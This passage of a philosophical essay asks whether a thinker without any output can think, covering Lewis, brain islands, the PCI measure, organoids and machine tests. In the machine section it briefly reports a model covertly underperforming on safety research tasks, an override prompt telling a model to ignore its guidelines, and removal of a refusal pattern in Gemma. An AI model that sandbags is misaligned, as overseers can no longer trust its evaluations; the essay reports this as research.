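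Lewis applied the same idea to belief and desire in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983). A man, Karl, might believe that he is a fool even though nothing he does suggests it, if he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in people generally. Lewis compared him to a faulty pocket calculator. A certain hardware state means that the number 6099241494 is in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of the same model. A badly made calculator in that state still has the number in its register, even if the state has different effects in that calculator.

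Lewis's view is the clearest model for the kind claim. Suppose an injury has destroyed every connection between a woman's thoughts and her readiness to act. On Lewis's view, she can still believe that it is raining because she is in the state that leads other people to take umbrellas. A person who has never moved can have beliefs for the same reason.

One objection is that a person's state of mind shouldn't depend on other people. Suppose the madman's state plays the role of hunger in him and a few others, and a plague then kills everyone else. He is no longer an exception, so Lewis's test might imply that his pain has turned into hunger, although nothing in him has changed. Lewis could reply that the test also covers how members of a population might have been. He admitted that he couldn't fully respect the intuition behind the objection. He also admitted that when it is unclear which population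 counts, there may be no fact about what someone believes.

The objection is much stronger for pain than for content. It is very hard to believe that deaths on another continent could end a toothache. It is less strange that what a state represents depends on things outside the person, just as the meaning of a word she uses depends partly on other speakers. But the calculator example supports the claim about kinds less than it seems to. A calculator's states stand for numbers partly because people designed it and read its display, and nobody designed Karl's brain or reads it.

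Lewis wrote that failures to play the usual role "cannot be too common", which limits how his theory can apply to Weather Watchers. He took belief, in the sense that concerned him, to be what governs behavior. Weather Watchers never act, so none of them is an exception to a rule that the others follow. On his theory, they would have beliefs only if their population included creatures that act. Counting them in the same population as human beings would meet this condition, but it is hard to see why beings on another planet, with different bodies, should belong to ours.

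The table gives each theory's verdict on the three thinkers.

| Theory | Newly paralyzed adult | Person who has never moved | Weather Watcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whyte's success semantics | Thinks, if a tendency in her brain is enough | Thinks, if her brain could direct action | Does not think |
| Stalnaker's dispositions | Thinks, on the same condition | Thinks, on the same condition | Does not think |
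| Millikan's functions | Thinks | Thinks | Thinks only if her ancestors' thoughts had useful effects |
| Dummett's requirement | Thinks, if "capable" is loose enough | Unclear | Does not think, if thought without language needs activity |
| Enactive perception | Thinks | Thinks, if watching things move is enough | Excluded by Noë, though his reasons don't clearly require it |
| Lewis's populations | Thinks | Thinks | Thinks only if her population includes creatures that act |

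### Content without action

If content can come from something other than action, these theories give no reason to exclude the Weather Watcher. Perhaps a state is about whatever causes it, so that an expectation of hail is about hail because hail clouds produce it. This view faces the *disjunction problem*. If a cloud of volcanic ash sometimes produces the same state, then the state is about hail clouds or ash clouds, and the Weather Watcher is never mistaken.

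Jerry Fodor proposed that ash clouds produce the state only because hail clouds do, while hail clouds would produce it even if ash clouds did not. It isn't clear that the dependence runs only one way, since both kinds of cloud may produce the state just by being gray. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophers' blog, reports that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University thought people there accepted that nobody had properly solved the problem. The post's author thought that Fodor, Millikan and others had made real progress.

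Theories that base content on action, like those that base it on causes, don't settle exactly what a thought is about. A frog snaps its tongue at flies, but also at small pellets rolled past it. Snapping benefited its ancestors because the small dark things around them were usually flies, and flies are food. This history fits equally well with the frog's state being about flies, food or small dark things.

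Inference could supply some of the meaning that causes do not. The Weather Watcher expects hard white lumps to fall from the cloud, and when only ash falls, she is surprised and stops expecting hail from clouds of that sort. She can therefore be wrong and correct herself without doing anything. Mellor and Bradley, in *Conditionals*, argue that believing an "if" statement is being disposed to infer its second part from its first, and she can have that disposition. But on their account, such a belief is true when the inference would not lead from a true belief to a false one, so the beliefs it connects must already have content.

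Inference alone can't determine what a thought is about, because a pattern of inferences may fit more than one subject. In projective geometry, swapping the words "point" and "line" throughout turns every theorem about the plane into another theorem. Someone who knew only which statements follow from which couldn't tell which word was about points. The Weather Watcher avoids this difficulty if the causes of some of her beliefs tie them to clouds and hail.

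Strawson thinks that conscious experience is essential for a thought to be about something. A chain of causes leads from the hail through the light to the eye, and nothing in the chain itself makes the hail the thing a person is thinking about. He holds that she thinks about the hail because she consciously takes her thought to be about it. This seems true to how thinking feels, but taking a thought to be about hail looks much like having a thought about hail, which is what he needed to explain.

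Experience also doesn't fully determine what a thought is about. Putnam imagined a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person there could have had the same experiences as a person here. But their thoughts about what was in the lakes would have been about different liquids, seemingly because different liquids had caused those thoughts.

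Lewis would deny that experience is an independent source of content. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he argued that knowing what Vegemite tastes like consists of being able to recognize the taste, imagine it, and predict one's own behavior, such as whether one would take a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Even if he is right, a Weather Watcher could recognize and imagine the feel of cold air. She would lack only the ability to predict her own behavior, since she will never have any.

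None of these sources seems to be enough alone, but a Weather Watcher has all three. Hail causes her beliefs about hail, those beliefs lead her to expect some things and not others, and she learns from experience when she was wrong. A defender of the behavioral requirement would have to find an uncertainty about the content of her thoughts that remains despite all this and that a disposition to take shelter would remove. The umbrella and frog examples suggest that such a disposition would leave much of the uncertainty unresolved.

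## Brains and other systems with no output

Weather Watchers are imaginary, but surgeons and biologists already produce living brain tissue that has no way of acting on anything. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, ask whether some of it could be conscious. They define an *island of awareness* as a stream of consciousness that gets no sensory input from the outside world or the body and can't be expressed in movement.

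An island of awareness need not be thinking, since it might experience only a dull ache or a patch of color. But if it were dreaming or remembering, it would be thinking without any output.

### Why ordinary tests can't reach an island

Some patients temporarily lose nearly all contact with their surroundings but remain conscious. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves, can take away all movement and much sensation, so that a patient seems brain-dead. Some of those who recovered remembered being vividly conscious while paralyzed. The anesthetic ketamine can also cut people off from their surroundings while they have intense, sometimes terrifying experiences. We know about these experiences because people described them afterward, which someone permanently cut off could not do.

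Doctors can't ask an island to imagine playing tennis either, because it can't hear the request. Passive tests fail for the same reason.

One candidate is a whole brain outside the skull. Bayne and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Vrselja's team removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and supplied them with oxygen and nutrients. This restored many cell functions for several hours, and the team saw some spontaneous signaling between neurons. EEG showed no brain-wide activity, but the solution contained a substance that suppresses neural activity, so nobody knows whether brain-wide activity would have appeared without it. Earlier researchers had kept guinea pig brains alive at low temperature without such drugs, and electrical signals still passed along chains of neurons. Neither experiment is direct evidence of awareness.

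### Disconnected cortex in awake children

A second candidate already exists in people who have had a *hemispherotomy*. In this operation, a surgeon treats a child's severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between the diseased part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the rest of the brain, leaving the disconnected part in place with its blood supply. Afterwards the child can say how she feels, but the disconnected cortex has no part in what she says.

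In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) studied 10 children who had had such operations. The surgery had disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the side and back of the brain in three. The researchers compared EEGs recorded while the children were awake, within a year before surgery and between seven months and three years after it.

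The researchers measured the strength of slow waves, those below two cycles per second, and the *spectral exponent*, which describes how steeply the power of brain activity falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anesthesia. After surgery, the disconnected cortex had stronger slow waves and a steeper fall in all 10 children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, it resembled a brain in deep non-REM sleep, while the matching area on the other side resembled an awake brain.

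This suggests that the disconnected cortex was not aware of anything. During slow waves, neurons in the cortex repeatedly stop firing, which interrupts the complex exchanges that consciousness seems to need. In Siclari's study, these waves were usually weaker when sleepers reported a dream.

But people sometimes report dreams from deep sleep, and some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite strong slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp could also miss a small region that was awake. The pattern also differed somewhat from natural sleep, with smaller, longer waves and no spindles, which are short bursts of faster activity. Two earlier fMRI studies had found that networks in disconnected hemispheres still worked together, including one that is active when people daydream. That is weak evidence of awareness because these networks can also keep working under general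 anesthesia.

Even if the disconnected cortex is unaware, this is little evidence that thought requires behavior. The operation cuts the cortex off from the muscles, but also from the brainstem and thalamus, which help keep it awake. Losing their signals is the more likely cause of the slow waves, because silencing the thalamus in experiments also produces them, whereas Scott Smith's brain activity looked normal when curare had paralyzed him. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing signals and perhaps restore some form of consciousness. If it did, the cortex would be awake but still have no output.

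### The perturbational complexity index

To find out whether an island is conscious, researchers need a measure that requires no response from it. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) proposed one, the *perturbational complexity index* (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They obtain it in four steps:

1. A magnetic coil outside the head sends a brief pulse through the skull and stimulates one area of the cortex. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the responses.
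2. EEG electrodes record how the brain responds in the first 300 milliseconds.
3. A computer estimates where the activity came from and fills in a table with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
4. A compression program, like those that shrink computer files, measures how much information the table contains.

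The index is then

PCI = (*c* log₂ *L*)/(*LH*),

where *L* is the number of entries in the table and *c* is the number of distinct patterns the program finds in it. *H* corrects for how many ones there are. If *p* is the share of ones, *H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). A large table filled at random would score about 1.

A brain gets a low score if the pulse affects only a small area, or if it makes many areas do the same thing, which produces a large but repetitive table. One volunteer scored 0.51 while awake, when the pulse set off varied activity in many areas. During non-REM sleep, the same pulse caused a brief local response, and the score was 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, but the score was only 0.23.

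The scores of 32 healthy, awake people ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 in non-REM sleep or under anesthetics that made people unconscious. Two patients with locked-in syndrome scored between 0.51 and 0.62.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, calibrated the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious, including some who had been conscious but disconnected from their surroundings during the test. The researchers found a cutoff that separated every conscious case from every unconscious one, but this is less impressive because they chose it using the same 150 people. In a better test, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients also scored above the cutoff. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, and those nine may have been conscious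 without showing it. In a separate sample, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) found high scores in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object that the cutoff depends on behavior and reports, which an island can't provide. Bayne and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They compare the index to early thermometers, which scientists had to check before they understood heat, and suggest extending it gradually from easier cases to harder ones. Researchers have already extended it to people who can't respond at the time, using the reports they give after waking from dreams or ketamine.

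This approach is reasonable for a whole human brain, but the cutoff becomes less reliable the more a system differs from the people used to calibrate it. Nobody has shown that 0.4 means the same thing in a disconnected hemisphere as in a sleeping adult. A high score also would not show that an island was thinking, because the index measures how complex the brain's response is, not what, if anything, is going through the mind.

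### Integrated information theory

The index was inspired by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*. In this theory, whether a system is conscious depends on how its parts affect one another. The theory's central quantity, Φ (phi), measures roughly how much the whole system constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts would do separately. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), researchers can in principle use the theory to determine whether, how much and in what way any system is conscious.

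According to integrated information theory, a system with no inputs or outputs could be conscious. Tononi argued in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) that the pathways carrying commands to the muscles don't contribute directly to consciousness, and cited locked-in patients and dreamers as evidence. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) goes further and predicts that a brain whose neurons were all silent could be conscious, as long as they were ready to respond. Michael Antony, who thought that disabling idle parts of Sam's brain couldn't end his pain, would find this hard to accept. The theory requires dispositions within a conscious system, but no disposition to outward behavior.

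Critics reject these predictions partly because the theory makes consciousness too common. The New York Times (2025) reports their complaint that it implies even plants might be slightly conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing that looks intelligent. Defenders can accept this result because they don't think consciousness requires intelligence. But then a high Φ is not evidence of thought, even if they are right about consciousness.

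In *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (2025), Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues argue that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. A conscious island would be a good example, because it could never confirm the prediction that it is conscious. Tononi and his colleagues replied that an earlier letter from these critics "had much fervor and little fact". Tononi's group can point out that PCI scores fall when people lose consciousness, as the theory predicts. However, PCI is not Φ, which nobody has calculated for a human brain. Someone could also expect complex brain activity to accompany consciousness without accepting the rest of the theory. *Integrated information theory* (2026) also cites an argument that Φ isn't well defined for physical systems in general.

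Rejecting the theory wouldn't rule out islands of awareness. Bayne and colleagues note that any theory that places the physical basis of consciousness entirely inside the brain allows for them. Another leading theory, for example, requires activity to spread suddenly through networks at the front and back of the brain, which could happen without a body.

### Brain tissue grown in a dish

Brain organoids are small three-dimensional structures grown from stem cells that resemble parts of a developing human brain. Some produce electrical waves that share features with those of premature babies. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (Dana Foundation, 2026) reports that researchers can now keep organoids for years and join several into working circuits. *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* (Starr, 2026) describes three connected organoids that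 learned something others couldn't. But scientists could find this out only by giving the tissue some kind of output, so it was not a system without output.

An organoid with no inputs or outputs would be closer to a Weather Watcher than any patient is, because it has never had a body to move. If one could think, it would be hard to say what it was disposed to do. According to Weiler's *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* (2026), the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni thinks it is possible to test whether such tissue has a mind. Bayne and colleagues warn that comparing its activity with a human brain's could mislead, because an organoid might produce familiar waves without being conscious, or be conscious while producing unfamiliar ones. There is currently no good reason to believe that any organoid thinks.

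### Whether a vat would have to be a body

Philosophers have long imagined a living brain in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the same signals it would get from a body. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, argue that this setup is much less simple than it looks. The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Its needs change from moment to moment, and blood flow has to increase wherever neurons become more active. The brain also controls hormones that raise blood sugar, and it constantly monitors the body's condition. A vat would have to respond to the brain in all these ways, so the brain and vat would regulate each other.

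Giving the brain normal experiences would be harder still, because whenever it sent a command to move its eyes, the computer would have to change the signals in the optic nerve to match. Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that, until someone shows otherwise, we should assume that a working vat would be a substitute body and that the vat and brain together would be an agent in the world.

The first half of this argument is convincing as biology, but regulating blood sugar isn't outward behavior, and a completely paralyzed patient's brain does it too. The second half concerns what it would take to reproduce ordinary perception, but a thinker might not need ordinary perception. Cosmelli and Thompson themselves say that if a vat kept the brain's self-regulation going, there would be reason to believe the brain had some kind of subjective experience, even before they add anything that lets it sense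 or act on the outside world.

They would reply that nobody can yet say which parts of this system produce consciousness and which only support it. That is a good reason not to assume that a brain alone is enough. But even if the brain needs a substitute heart and liver, it might not need substitute hands.

### Thinkers without senses

The usual brain in a vat has both inputs and outputs, because a computer sends it signals and reads its commands. Other famous examples remove the inputs. In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully grown and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching each other. Avicenna thought the man would affirm his own existence without affirming that he had limbs. On a common reading, Avicenna meant to show that the self is distinct from the body.

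Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, points out that the floating man still has the capacity to see and may feel the position of his body. He could presumably also kick or shout. Chalmers therefore describes *pure thinkers*, which can think but have never been able to sense anything and don't even have mental images. As he describes them, they have no outputs either. His argument is roughly this:

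1. We can conceive of a pure thinker, such as one that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers.
2. What we can conceive of is possible unless there is some specific reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no such reason in this case.
4. So pure thinkers are possible.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Chalmers considers theories that base thought on the senses, the environment, the body or action, and replies that the evidence for each supports a claim about only some thoughts. Thinking about red may require having seen colors, but it is hard to see why thinking about the number two would. He allows that arithmetic may involve mental action, but finds it much less plausible that arithmetic requires an ability to move. He admits that his arguments are quick and that someone might discover a hidden connection between thinking and sensing. He also thinks that a human born without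 any working senses would very likely never learn to think.

The table shows why a thinker without senses is different from a thinker without output.

| Thinker | Can it sense? | Can it act outwardly? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Watcher | Yes | No |
| Floating man | Yes, but almost nothing stimulates his senses | Yes, presumably |
| Usual brain in a vat | It gets artificial signals | Its commands reach a computer |
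| Pure thinker | No | No |
| Island of awareness | No | No |
| Pure thinker with a printer | No | Yes |

Lacking senses limits what a thinker can think about. According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could judge that it exists and that something causes its thoughts, but it couldn't fully grasp what red is or think about water as we do. Its thoughts about the outside world would mostly concern abstract structure. The possibility of a pure thinker is therefore harder to defend than that of a Weather Watcher, because a pure thinker's thoughts must get their content without any perception of things like clouds or hail.

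Losing output needn't limit a thinker's subject matter in this way. A Weather Watcher can think about a particular cloud but never tell anyone. A pure thinker with a printer could publish its proof about prime numbers without ever having seen a page.

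## How tests of machines can miss thinking

A thinking machine could go on proving theorems after someone unplugged its printer, its only means of output, but it would fail any test that required an answer. The best-known test of machines, the imitation game, requires answers. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which.

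Turing admitted that a thinking machine might lose the imitation game. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A machine might also do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what people do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right total at once might lose because it was too fast and accurate to pass for a person.

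Turing called this objection very strong but set it aside because it need not trouble us if someone can build a machine that plays the imitation game well. That is reasonable because he wanted to know whether any imaginable computer would do well, and a single success would settle that, however many other thinking machines failed. His reply doesn't help someone who has tested a particular machine and seen it fail.

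Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives more reasons why an intelligent machine might fail a test. A good judge might recognize it by its "machinish" style. The judge could instead be asked whether the machine is as intelligent as an average person, rather than whether it is a person, but a prejudiced judge might mistake the same style for stupidity. A machine might also believe that acting intelligently is against its interests. Something a little like this may already happen, since OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models sometimes did worse work without saying so.

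Block considered defining intelligence as a *capacity* to respond sensibly, meaning that a system would respond sensibly if certain internal conditions held, such as having no curare (a paralyzing drug) in its blood or no blown fuses. This definition lets a paralyzed person or a broken machine count as intelligent. But a tester who gets no reply can't tell whether the machine has a blown fuse or lacks the capacity to respond sensibly.

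### How much a failure should change our minds

Suppose that a share *p* of some group of systems can think. A test detects a share *s* of the thinkers (its sensitivity), and a share *c* of the non-thinkers fail it. The thinkers that fail then make up *p*(1 − *s*) of the whole group, and the non-thinkers that fail make up (1 − *p*)*c*. So the probability that a system thinks, given that it failed, is

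*p*(1 − *s*)/[*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*].

If *p* is 0.5, *s* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.95, this comes to 0.2/0.675, or about 0.30. The failure is evidence against thought, but there is still a nearly one in three chance that the system thinks.

A system with no output fails the test whether or not it thinks, so *s* is 0 and *c* is 1. The formula then reduces to *p*, so failing doesn't change the probability that the system thinks. The table gives the results for several sensitivities and starting probabilities, with *c* at 0.95 except in the last row.

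| Sensitivity of the test | Starting probability 0.10 | Starting probability 0.50 | Starting probability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 0, for a system with no output | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Repeating a test helps only if the failures are independent. With the figures in the first example, five independent failures would reduce the probability that the machine thinks from 0.5 to about 0.01. But a machine with a broken printer fails every time for the same reason, so the later failures add no evidence to the first.

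It is also hard to estimate *s* for machines. Doctors could try their brain tests on patients who followed commands at the bedside, and found that the tests missed most of them. There is no agreed set of thinking machines to test in the same way. But researchers can study narrower capacities and look for what would make a machine fail a test even if it had the capacity.

### Why a capable machine might fail

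The table lists five causes of false negatives. Its last column is about the disposition to give the answer that would reveal the capacity.

| Cause | Example | What happens to the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| No output channel | A computer that someone built without a screen or any other output | It is absent from the computer as a whole. If there is a screen but it is switched off, the disposition is masked |
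| Wrong format | A question about letters, put to a program that receives whole chunks of words | It is untriggered, because the letters never reach the program separately |
| Extra task demands | A reasoning problem with too little time to work it out | It is masked by the time limit |
| Trained denial | A program that has learned to say "no" to questions about its inner states | It is masked, if the program has anything to report |
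| Dependence on the prompt | A program that answers correctly only when someone explains the question in a certain way | It is untriggered by other prompts |

Only the first cause can make behavior impossible. The other causes are easier to study because they affect machines that can answer, so researchers can remove the obstacle and see what changes.

### Capacities that only some prompts bring out

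Some of the clearest recent evidence comes from language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity and then ask the model about it. They know the right answer in advance because they made the change.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues tested whether a model called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect a concept they had injected into its internal activity. While the model processed the start of a conversation, they added a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as death or music. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. They had fixed the model's earlier reply, so the model couldn't find the answer by noticing that it had said something odd.

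When the researchers asked the model whether it detected an injection, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. They then added a text to the prompt explaining how a model might have access to its own earlier states. The probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. Someone who had used only the first prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't detect injections.

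The researchers also looked at how the answer developed through the model's 64 layers. Even when the model went on to say "no", signs of the injection appeared in the later layers and then faded in the last two or three. So the simple question may have failed to trigger the model's disposition to answer correctly, and the final layers may also have masked that disposition.

No single prompt worked best for every model. Qwen was most accurate, at 84%, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient and added meaningless filler text. The text about access to earlier states, which had helped Qwen, lowered a larger model's accuracy (Llama-3.3-70B) from 75% to 38%. Injections also changed Qwen's answers to some confusing questions about other subjects, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so part of the effect may be general uncertainty. But Qwen could often pick the injected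 concept from a list of nine, which general uncertainty doesn't explain.

A test for injected concepts can sometimes work without explaining the experiment to the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It said "yes" in 42% of trials with an injected concept and 20% of trials without one. Detecting an injected concept is a narrow skill, and a system could think without it. These experiments show how much a test's sensitivity can depend on the wording of a question.

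### Trained denial

After training a language model on general text, developers usually train it further on sample conversations and on people's preferences between answers. This *post-training* can teach the model to deny having thoughts or feelings.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that researchers weakened this habit in a model called Gemma 3 by removing a pattern of activity that goes with refusing requests. The model then detected 63.8% of injected concepts, up from 10.8%, while its false positive rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

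If half of all trials include an injection, the formula gives a 47% chance that a trial included one when the ordinary model outputs "no", and a 28% chance when the altered model outputs "no".

The alteration seems to have uncovered a disposition that had been masked, rather than given the model a new one. The researchers found that, before they removed anything, the model already had features that respond to an injection and others that produce "no" by default unless the first group suppresses them.

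Post-training does more than hide a capacity. Before post-training, Gemma produced reports of detecting something about as often without an injection as with one. Preference training seems to have made the model's reports informative as well as making "yes" answers less likely. Undoing all of that training would therefore not make the reports more reliable.

Denials of consciousness are harder to assess, because nobody knows the right answer. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, studied 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model chose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, wrote something, and then answered a survey about what the activity had been like. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations when choosing a prompt, but denied having experiences in 85% when answering the survey. DeTure argues that a model trained to misreport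 its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. That goes too far, because a model could be unreliable on one subject and still give good answers about its arithmetic.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the denials of consciousness by a small model, OLMo 2, to the sample conversations used for its post-training. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred well over 2,000 times per billion words or word-pieces in those conversations, compared with about 0.28 times per billion in a collection of general text like the one the model first learned from. After post-training, the model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 trials when Šekrst simply asked. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25.

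Šekrst concludes that trained denials of consciousness are no better evidence than trained claims of it. The formula supports her conclusion. If developers teach every model to say "no" regardless of what goes on inside it, *s* is close to 0 and *c* is close to 1, so the denial leaves the starting probability almost unchanged. A trained denial is also not a sign that the model is hiding something, because a model with no inner life could learn the same sentence.

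### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long distinguished *competence*, an underlying capacity, from *performance*, how well someone shows that capacity on a particular occasion. A nervous student may know the material and still fail the exam. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction (as explained in *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). People often get instructions and practice before a test, while a machine may get neither.

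Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in complicated sentences. Only the people had received training and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

The format of a test's questions or answers can also hide a capacity. Language models became known for miscounting the letters in words like "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive this word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so its mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Van Duijn and colleagues mention that a model without post-training may be unable to reply in the form that a false-belief test requires. The probabilities it gives to different endings of the story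 can still show that it distinguishes what a character believes from what is true.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared harder and easier ways of testing the same capacity. In one of their problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right one is $1.50. The harder test required a model to write the answer. The easier one checked only whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one.

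Models did better on the easier versions of several kinds of task, and the difference was greatest for small models and those with less training. Similarly, babies of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word.

Making a test easier may also lower *c*. A forced choice between two answers raises *s*, but a system that picks at random will be right half the time. Researchers can deal with this by asking many questions, since a system that guesses is unlikely to get much more than half of them right.

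Limits on processing can also mask a capacity. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat its internal processing many times before it writes anything. It had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, it favored "jars". Further repetitions, which produced no output, led it to favor the correct answer, "glow sticks".

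A machine may also reach a limit on output length before it finishes answering. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports tests with such a limit. Qwen models gave no usable answer in 52 of 450 attempts at math problems, though they answered all 450 questions in another set under the same limit. Scoring a missing answer as wrong counts an unfinished calculation as a mistake.

Sometimes one process inside a machine interferes with another. Millière and Rathkopf cite models that had learned a general method for a kind of addition but still got new problems wrong because answers they had memorized interfered. The models improved once further training removed the memorized answers.

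A skeptic can fairly complain that these distinctions could excuse any failure. In one dispute, models that could solve letter-sequence puzzles did much worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Critics took this as evidence that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the new puzzles also required counting the positions of letters, which the models did badly. This reply is worth taking seriously because it can be tested. If counting is the problem, the models should do well when they have a tool that counts for them. An excuse gives us no reason to think a model has a capacity unless we can use it to predict when the model would succeed.

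### Why silence is not a sign of thought

A stone also fails the imitation game. It has no output channel, it can't understand the questions, and no prompt has ever brought out any abilities it might have. If we gave a stone one chance in a trillion of thinking before the test, its failure would not change that estimate. This reasoning keeps us from unfairly dismissing a possible thinker, but only other evidence can raise the probability that a silent thing thinks.

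The best such evidence would be that the machine used to answer questions. If a computer discussed geometry on its screen this morning and someone has since switched the screen off, we have the same reason as before to credit it with whatever capacities it showed. It would be almost as good to know that the machine runs an exact copy of a program that answers well. Suppose two computers run the same program on the same data, but only one has a screen. If the one with the screen is thinking, it would be strange to deny that the other is too, just as it was strange to say that an idle machine in the next room could stop the finkish thinker from adding.

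If a machine has never answered and isn't a copy of anything, evidence that it thinks has to come from its internal workings. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment with the board game Othello that shows what such evidence might look like. Researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a board. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they changed this internal record, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, so the record represented the board and the model used it to predict moves.

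Finding such a record would make it more likely that a silent machine thinks, particularly if the machine combined the record with other information to reach new conclusions. Complexity alone would be much weaker evidence. The weather and waterfalls are very complex, but neither seems to keep track of anything or work anything out.

### Calibrating tests of internal states

Someone who looks inside a silent machine has to know what the activity there means. The Othello researchers could check their interpretation because the model produced moves, but they could still have been wrong. They read the board from the model's internal activity with a second program, called a *probe*, which was complicated enough that it might have computed the position itself. Later researchers showed that a much simpler probe could also read the board if it labeled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black"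 and "white".

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) tested whether models believe their own denials. They calibrated the test on systems that can respond, starting with questions whose answers they knew, such as whether humans can get bruises. To separate what a model takes to be true from what it is about to say, they sometimes told it to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. They also asked about knowledge that models probably have but learn to deny, such as how to assemble firearms. They then trained programs to tell from the models' internal activity in these cases whether the true answer was "yes", and tested the programs on questions held back from training.

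Researchers used programs that look for signs of untruthfulness to check models' answers about whether they were sentient. The models answered that humans are sentient but that they themselves are not, and the programs found no clear sign that these denials were untruthful. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that models claimed experiences more often when features linked to deception were suppressed. Suppressing those features may only have weakened the models' trained habit of denial, so the result does not establish that the denials are lies.

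Kaiser and Enderby's method is better suited to finding out what models believe, because it compares the denials with known truths and known falsehoods. But a model can be sincere and still be wrong about itself. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about a model's own mind, so it is also uncertain whether a program that works on questions about bruises works equally well on these.

If we apply such a test to a machine with no output, we assume that it works like the machines the test was calibrated on. That assumption is safer for a copy of a machine that answers than for a machine with a completely different design. Millière and Rathkopf warn against *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a system isn't really competent if it solves problems differently from people. Block similarly argued that it would be chauvinist to call Martians unintelligent because their minds processed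 information differently. A test calibrated on machines that answer could miss thinking in a machine that has no output and works differently, so a negative result from examining a machine's internals can also be false.

### What behavioral tests do well

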